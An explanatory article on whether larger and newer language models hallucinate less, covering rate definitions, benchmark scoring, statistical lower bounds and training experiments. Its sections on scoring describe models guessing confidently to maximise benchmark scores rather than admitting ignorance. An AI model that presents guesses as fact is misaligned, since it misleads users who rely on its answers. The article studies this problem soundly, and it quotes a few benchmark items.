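# Do larger and newer language models hallucinate less, and does fluency make their errors harder to detect?

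## What counts as a hallucination, and how its rate is calculated

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one such model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

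One might expect newer and larger language models to hallucinate less. A common worry is that the better a model writes, the harder its remaining mistakes are to spot. IBM Think, the company's news site, says users have noticed this since the earliest chatbots, but cites no study. Researchers can measure both effects, but not everyone who reports a "hallucination rate" has measured the same thing.

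### Errors about the world and errors about a document

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover false statements about the world.

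An answer can be a hallucination in one of these senses and not in the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a text that says Google was founded in 2001, and a model that answers 1998. The answer is factually correct, but it is unfaithful to the text. If the model had copied the date from the text, its answer would have been faithful but wrong.

The two kinds of error also require different checks. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary states that it exceeded them. Anyone with the article can catch that error. In another example, the model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, and a reader would need a source outside the conversation to find that out.

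Technical papers often call these errors "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meanings of those terms have also changed. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source document neither supports nor contradicts; some newer tests use the term for a departure from the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition affects what a test measures, and it agrees with researchers who would reserve "hallucination" for answers that depart from the evidence the model was supposed to use. Under that definition, the Nobel mistake is a factuality error, not a hallucination. Most work on model size and release date uses the wider sense, which includes such mistakes. The plain descriptions "error about the world" and "error about a supplied document" avoid this ambiguity.

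Whether a model presents a claim as fact also matters. Liu and colleagues argue that a test should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. Many tests don't make this distinction, as the grading rules below show.

### Answering, guessing and abstaining

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size) until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's article on the Kalai paper, points out that this text has no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday can't be predicted that way, but some date is still the likely continuation of "her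 birthday is", whether or not the right one appeared in the text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and answer questions, and they train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know. The finished system can therefore give an answer that its training supports, guess, or abstain. How readily it guesses depends partly on how developers score it, since most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

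To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. *Introducing SimpleQA* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which gets 75% of answers right among those it gives with 75% confidence. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, or by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Using stated percentages, OpenAI found that its 2024 models consistently claimed more confidence than their accuracy warranted. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. For example, a model that gives every answer 20% confidence and gets 20% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but 80% of its answers are wrong.

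### Three rates from the same answers

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer: which Dutch player, for instance, scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). A second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Write C for the number of correct answers, W for wrong ones and A for abstentions. Accuracy is C / (C + W + A), correct answers as a share of all questions asked. The errors allow three different fractions:

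- **Share of wrong answers**, W / (C + W + A): wrong answers as a share of all questions asked.
- **Wrong share of attempts**, W / (C + W): wrong answers as a share of the questions the model tried to answer.
- **Artificial Analysis hallucination rate**, W / (W + A): wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly.

The last of these comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the model-rating company Artificial Analysis. The test also has a grade for partly correct answers, which are accurate but not specific enough. These count only in the denominator, so if P is their number, the full formula is W / (P + W + A). SimpleQA has no such grade, so P is zero there.

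OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Share of wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong share of attempts | 75 / 99 = 76% | 26 / 48 = 54% |
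| Artificial Analysis hallucination rate | 75 / 76 = 99% | 26 / 78 = 33% |

In the table, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Per 100 questions, it attempts 51 more than the newer model and gets 2 more right and 49 more wrong. People also use the phrase "hallucination rate" loosely. OpenAI applies it to the share of questions answered incorrectly, which is 75% for o4-mini, while the Artificial Analysis formula gives 99% for the same replies. When gpt-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is still wrong more often than right, which is not clear from its 26% error rate alone.

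OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the SimpleQA questions are faulty, so a two-point gap in accuracy is too small to support a conclusion. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found incorrect labels, repeated questions and a skewed choice of topics in the original, and cut it down to 1,000 questions. These flaws don't come close to explaining the 49-point gap in wrong answers. However, OpenAI kept mostly questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had already answered incorrectly, so o4-mini's 75% error rate on the test is a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary use. The grading rules also count a reply as incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even when the model hedges that part. For example, a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect, though the model hardly presented van Dijk's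 goal as fact.

The three rates can also change by different amounts as models improve. For example, a model might know 20 answers out of 100, guess wrongly on 40 and abstain on 40, while its successor knows 60, guesses wrongly on 20 and abstains on 20. The share of all answers that are wrong falls from 40% to 20%, and the share of attempted answers that are wrong falls from 67% to 25%. The Artificial Analysis hallucination rate stays at 50%, because it measures only how often a model guesses wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. Depending on the rate used, a headline could defensibly say that the new model hallucinates half as much as the old one or just as much.

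A model can also give fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often, with no gain in knowledge. Jackson and colleagues therefore also publish a net score, essentially the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the SimpleQA figures, this comes to −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. They acknowledge the odd result that a model that declined every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

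The hallucination rate also depends on the instructions given with the questions. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if confident. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Models then almost never abstain, so the share of wrong answers is close to 100% minus accuracy. Rates from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

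### Larger and newer

A newer model isn't necessarily larger, and the newer model in the OpenAI example is not known to be larger than the older one. "Larger" usually means that a model has more parameters, and sometimes that it was trained with more compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Newer models differ in other ways too. They are trained on later text, have different post-training, and often use reasoning or a web search that lets them look up facts instead of recalling them. Any of these changes could affect the hallucination rate even if the parameter count stayed the same.

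Newer models are not always larger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had shifted its effort to post-training. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, which covers an earlier generation, estimated that the leading models after GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had shrunk by a factor of nearly ten, though Epoch called its figures for the closed models rather uncertain.

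Separating the effect of a model's size from that of its release date requires models of known size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and asked them 1,400 factual questions ranging from the familiar to the very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at equal size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. The study measured how much models know, so it does not show whether newer models guess less when they do not know the answer.

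Outsiders cannot repeat that exercise for most commercial models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size.

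Li tried to estimate how many parameters a closed model has from the obscure facts it can recall. He says the estimates may be off by a factor of about three in either direction, and the error may be larger. An earlier version of his paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code after removing ambiguous questions and a scoring step that had favored small models. The estimate dropped to about 1.5 trillion, but they trust neither number. They did confirm that newer open-weight models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size.

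### What makes an error hard to detect

The miss rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that a person checking them accepts as right. Multiplying it by the rates above gives the rate of errors that readers fail to catch. If a model answers 40 questions in 100 wrongly and readers miss 30% of the errors, they accept 12 wrong answers. If its successor answers 20 wrongly and readers miss 60%, they also accept 12. So when errors become harder to detect, the number that readers miss can rise, fall or stay the same.

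Programs can also look for errors. A detector that has the source document can test whether a summary contradicts it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such contradictions as often easier to find than plausible additions that the document never mentions, which may require outside knowledge or fact-checking. Other detectors ask the model related questions and look for inconsistent answers, a method that Kalai and colleagues mention in passing. Neither method depends on how a sentence strikes a reader, so a detector's success or failure is poor evidence of how well people spot errors.

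It is hard to identify which feature of a text misleads human readers. Fluency is how smoothly a text reads. Confident wording, length and detail are separate properties, although a polished chatbot answer tends to have them all. For example, the Nobel mistake described earlier could be worded as "It was Haruki Murakami", which is fluent, confident and short. "I think it may have been Haruki Murakami" is just as fluent but much less confident. "Winner 2023 literature prize Murakami, is certain" is confident but reads badly. The version in Liu and colleagues adds that he won for novels about alienation and surrealism, which makes the answer longer and more detailed, and the description of his novels is true. A reader who believes this version may be responding to the smooth sentence, the missing hedge or the accurate description of the novels. Only an experiment that varies one of these while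 holding the others fixed can separate their effects.

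## What statistical theory predicts about model size

A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never read it can only guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this observation to derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model hallucinates. The bound depends on how often facts recur in the training text, but not on the number of parameters.

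### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala chose conditions that favour the model. The training text contains no false statements, the world does not change, and each document states at most one fact. They consider only arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. One example is that a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday, which a model could not infer from text about other people's lunches. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to infer that 17 is less than 252,395.

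Bounding the errors requires knowing how many such facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text alone, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of statements whose fact appears exactly once, divided by the total number of statements. It works because removing a statement removes its fact from the text only if the fact appeared once. The estimate is therefore the share of statements whose fact appears in no other statement, and the next statement from the same source should contain a new fact about as often.

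Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements. Of these, 80 million are about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 20 million are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Since 20% of the statements are about people in the second group, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. The calculation counts statements rather than people. If the 80 million statements covered only 4 million people, 83% of the people in the text would appear just once, but the share of statements about them would still be 20%.

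The last step uses calibration. Kalai and Vempala group possible statements by how likely the model is to generate them, and call the model calibrated if each group's average probability equals its average frequency in real text. This differs from the usual sense, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Pretraining moves a model towards this condition because it optimizes for good prediction. In the example, unseen people account for 20% of real birthday statements, so at least about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must be claims absent from its training data. Whatever dates the model gives, on average 364 out of 365 of these claims will be wrong, so roughly 20% of its birthday statements will be hallucinations even though its training data contained no errors.

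In full, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With 100 million documents, 7/√n is only 0.0007. The ratio of true to false facts is also tiny for lunches, because there are vastly more possible false reports than true ones. For birthdays, each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the term containing that ratio is 300/364, or 0.82. This is more than the entire 20%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays. A later version, described below, fixes this.

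In general, this lower bound cannot be made much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises the facts it has read and repeats them, except that with a probability equal to the once-seen share, it picks an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a chatbot, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the once-seen share.

The theorem covers any learning method, so adding parameters does not change the bound. Adding text might not lower it either, because in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once as the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala argue that their theory also explains why modern models hallucinate more than the older trigram models, which chose each word based on the previous two. Trigram models mostly produced gibberish, so they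 rarely produced plausible falsehoods.

Size may matter for facts that recur. Article titles appear on CVs, in indexes and in other papers, so the theorem does not explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters must store a great deal besides titles.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that, in this theory, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the source contains all the relevant facts and no errors.

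*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations. The reduction was largest where many facts appeared only once. These results support the mechanism in a simplified setting, but they don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's error rate comes from it.

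### From writing statements to judging them

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, extended the theory to include prompts and the answer "I don't know". It also related generating text to the easier task of classifying statements as valid or errors. Half of the test statements come from the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement.

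Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Without prompts, the result is:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that consists of statements above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

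The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately:

- **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share m of the training text, and therefore m/2 of the test. Apart from the gap δ, the model must also devote a share m of its output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that space, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors fill the rest.

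Adding the two cases gives the inequality. In the birthday example, the classifier can do no better than chance on people it has never seen, so it mislabels half of the statements about them. Those people account for 20% of the material, so the classification error is 10%, and doubling it gives the 20% from before.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For birthdays, the bound is the once-seen share minus 2/364, the model's miscalibration, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If the once-seen share is 20% and N is 100 million, even a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of its birthday responses wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the last term alone would subtract about 90 percentage points and push the bound below zero, so the bound is useful only for large training sets.

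The 18% estimate also depends on people asking about different birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the proportions differ, but users would see fewer errors if they asked mostly about well-known people such as Einstein.

Another simplification is that every answer counts as either valid or wrong. A biography with one incorrect date is an error, just like one that the model invented entirely. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes graded scores instead, and Kalai and colleagues themselves accept that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers.

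### Which errors more parameters can cure

The classification view distinguishes two causes of error that a larger model does not remove, though users cannot tell them apart. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with ten times as many parameters has no more information about it than the smaller one. The second is that some questions require an infeasible calculation. Kalai and colleagues use the example of decrypting a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program does much better than guessing.

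The other cause of errors is a model too weak to capture a pattern that does exist. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "out of" in both sentences. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can choose the right word from the pronoun at the start.

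More parameters can help when a model's structure is too limited for the task, but so can reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters but was still a poor model for counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Part of the problem is that models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and reasoning lets them recover the letters.

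A model is also weak if it lacks room for facts it has read many times, and greater size should help directly with this. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats memory as a compressed record of which statements are facts. It derives how many bits per fact a program needs to keep its errors on facts and non-facts below chosen levels. When memory is limited, making the best use of it produces some hallucination. Extra memory allows fewer errors, but only on facts that the training text supplied. The theory does not determine how many facts a real model stores per parameter, so researchers have to measure this.

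The bounds leave out errors that come from mistakes in the training text. A model can learn the text accurately and so repeat a popular misconception in it. More capacity does not remove these errors, although post-training reduces them somewhat.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it never read. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests discourages this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is:

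c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

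Setting t to zero removes the penalty, and the expected score for a guess becomes c, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses a date for each of 3,650 birthdays it hasn't learned should get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. On a test that counts only correct answers, it would finish about 10 points ahead of a model that abstains every time. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would finish about 10,910 points behind.

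Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They want the main tests to state a confidence threshold for answering in their instructions, instead of relying on specialised hallucination tests. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

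A larger model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on, so its share of wrong answers should fall. But accuracy-only scoring rewards models of every size for guessing when they don't know the answer, so the theory gives no reason to expect size alone to lower the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers.

This is an argument about what maximises a score, and Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under their proposed rules to see whether it guessed less. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its many abstentions and slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

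### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a different argument to reach a much broader conclusion. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct output, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. They list every model in a given class, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and number all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than entry 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than entry 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong at every stage of training, and a refinement of the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

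Making a model larger does not eliminate hallucination. Xu and colleagues accept that more parameters let a model capture more complicated rules, which can remove some errors. But some tasks grow too quickly for this to be enough. For example, there are about a quadrillion strings of 50 letters that use only A and B, and the number doubles with each extra letter. Adding layers to a model does not change how its computing time grows, so listing every string soon takes more computation than any such model can do.

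The proof does little to explain why a model gets Kalai's birthday wrong, because answering that question takes almost no computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for hallucinations on problems a model is computationally able to solve. Their theorem also does not apply to systems that receive information from an outside source, such as a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a user a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users see a failure less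 than once in a million questions.

Kalai and colleagues deny that finished systems must hallucinate. They describe a program that never does, because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their theorem concerns models that must eventually answer a question outside their training data. The two sides differ mainly over how much a system has to answer before it counts as a language model. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

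It also worsens calibration. By the inequality above, a model that makes few errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, meaning its output no longer matches the statistics of its training text. The 2025 paper reprints a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that this happens. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct after pretraining, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred outputs. Kalai and Vempala had used the same chart to argue that post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration.

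The chart shows that one model from 2023 lost calibration, but it does not show that the model hallucinated less in exchange. It also measures confidence in the options A to D, which Kalai and Vempala note is different from the calibration in their theorems. A poorly calibrated model does not necessarily guess less, since a model that guesses with too much confidence is also miscalibrated. By contrast, a model that abstains whenever it does not know the answer could have a large δ and still report its confidence accurately.

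### Whether small models find it easier to know their limits

In its article on the 2025 paper, OpenAI argues that avoiding hallucinations doesn't require a large model, and that a small model may more easily identify the limits of its knowledge. For example, when asked a question in Māori, a model with no knowledge of the language can simply respond that it has none, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

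Suppose the small model can't answer any of 100 questions in Māori. If it has been trained to abstain on anything in Māori, it makes no errors. A larger model might be able to answer 50 correctly and have a plausible but false candidate answer for another 20. If it abstains on only half of those 20, it gives 50 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. The larger model hallucinates more, but most users who speak Māori would prefer it.

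The difficulty in this example comes from partial knowledge, which small models also have plenty of. A model that knows no Māori may know some French, and it then has the same difficulty with questions in French that the larger model has with questions in Māori. A model may still answer when it doesn't know the answer at all, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

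OpenAI supports the remark by saying that calibration requires much less computation than accuracy. The 2025 paper does describe a calibrated model that needs very little computation, one that gives every possible statement the same probability. That model satisfies the theorem's condition without having learned any language, and nearly everything it produces is wrong. To abstain well, a model needs higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and neither theorem establishes how that ability changes with size.

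## Experiments with models trained from scratch on known facts

When a commercial chatbot gets a fact wrong, outsiders can rarely tell whether the model never saw the fact, learned a mistake from its training text, or saw the fact but failed to retain it. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on facts they have selected or invented, so they can check whether a model ever saw the right answer. This helps them isolate failures of retention, which extra parameters should reduce.

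*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used this approach to study the effect of model size directly. It concluded that larger models hallucinate less but that their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect. The evidence that they hallucinate less is good, but the evidence about detection is much weaker because the score used to measure it falls whenever errors become rarer.

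### Size, repetition and the number of facts

Google's Knowledge Graph stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate (the relation) and object. A triplet might link an album to one of its tracks, for example. Hron and colleagues turned each triplet into a short string, with a marker before each part, and trained models to predict the strings piece by piece. They then tested the models by giving them a subject and a predicate and having them fill in the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the data did not list that object for the pair. The models could not abstain, so the share of all questions they answered wrongly is the same as the share of attempted questions they answered wrongly.

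Each triplet appeared only once in this data, whereas ordinary text repeats well-known facts many times. A model therefore saw each fact once per pass over the data. Hron and colleagues kept all the facts about a subject together when they divided the data, because a model could otherwise infer a person's age in the test set from their birth date in the training set. They held back 19,311 triplets entirely.

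The models ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters. The team trained models for between 1 and 200 passes on 1% of the data (about 6.5 million triplets), up to 20 passes on 10% of the data, and up to two passes on the full 556 million triplets.

For a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models generally hallucinated less, although two mid-sized models got slightly worse late in training. Adding facts raised the hallucination rate for a model of the same size trained for the same number of passes over the data. By contrast, adding more ordinary text usually improves a model's predictions. Hron and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text repeats facts and phrasing, so a larger body of it contains proportionally less to memorise.

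Even the largest, longest-trained model on the 1% set still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen up to 200 times. Much of this error came from randomness in how the model chose its answers, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer in proportion to the probability it assigns, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely next piece of text, and the error rate dropped to about 1.5%.

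Many questions had several right answers, such as those asking who wrote a scientific paper. When Hron and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, models at low temperatures gave fewer of the right answers. They also made fewer false claims, partly because they made fewer different claims overall.

On facts missing from the training data, no model got its hallucination rate below 50%. Some of these answers must have been guessable from patterns, but track names and birth dates are not, and the bound on once-seen facts concerns facts of this kind. Models needed at least 20 or so passes through the training data to bring errors on seen facts close to their minimum, but training beyond that tended to make performance on unseen facts worse. Developers normally make only one or a few passes. The best models were also about ten times the size given by a widely used 2022 rule for that amount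 of text.

The 5% figure does not predict error rates for chatbots, because these models were tiny by current standards and learned from bare triplets without grammar or paraphrase. But the training data contained the right answers and no wrong ones, so the experiment does show that larger models and more repetition reduce recall errors.

### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage more exactly by using invented facts. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and a working city determined by the employer. Because the random values were independent of one another, the researchers could calculate how much information each contained. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so recording it takes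 about 16 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

They then estimated how many bits a model had stored from how accurately it predicted these details. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters, and a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of somewhat under four million of these people. With only 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A larger model can therefore partly make up for less repetition, but it stores rare facts less efficiently.

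How much a model retains also depends on the rest of its training text. When seven-eighths of the text was "junk" with no useful facts, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker before every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, reduced the 20-fold loss to a factor of two. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore retain very different amounts. Compression can widen the gap further. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

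Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, if it saw every fact often enough. Li's work on knowledge probes cites two other estimates. Morris and colleagues (2025) put capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Lu and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic and extrapolated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

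These capacities help explain the DeepMind results. At 1 bit per parameter, the largest model had room for about 250 bits per triplet on the 1% set, many times what a birth date requires. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain its last few errors. Random sampling is a more likely cause, since the error rate fell from 5% to 1.5% at temperature zero. On the full database, even 2 bits per parameter would have left under 6 bits per triplet, so no amount of training would have let that model memorise everything. The comparison is rough, since invented biographies differ from real database entries, but it shows why size helps most when a model has more facts to learn than it has room for.

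### Teaching a trained model new facts

In post-training, developers often train a model on answers written by people or other models, and some of those answers contain facts the model has never learned. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches it to make claims unsupported by anything it has learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first asked the model many factual questions, ten times each, with different sample questions and answers each time. They recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones on each attempt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples.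 Each copy's set was the same size but had a different proportion of unknown facts. They tested each copy on separate questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to its accuracy on the test questions. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the training set contained.

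They summarised the pattern in a formula:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

A model trained on a set of facts that is half known and half unknown to it should score about 40.6% if it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% if it has learned both. The drop was larger in the extreme case of a copy trained only on unknown facts, which fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. Another copy, trained equally long on facts that the original sometimes got right, still scored 97.5% on those questions. So learning the new facts, rather than long training alone, caused most of the drop.

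Gekhman and colleagues used drops in accuracy to measure increases in hallucination, which is reasonable here because the model answered every question. They tested only one model size, so their results cannot show whether larger models are less susceptible to the effect.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then made no progress for a while, and then began to attach details to individuals. At that point they also began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about people who were not in their training data. Fine-tuning on new people erased much of what a model had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back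 in restored only part of what was lost.

Zucchet and colleagues traced the loss mainly to the layers that store associations, where new entries overwrote old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a follow-up study that found newly taught answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which suggests overgeneralisation. Updating a model with recent facts could therefore make it less reliable on older ones, unless the developer stops training early or filters the examples.

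The models in Zucchet's experiments were overconfident about people missing from their training data, but less confident than they were about people in the data. A program that detected this difference could flag some of the errors.

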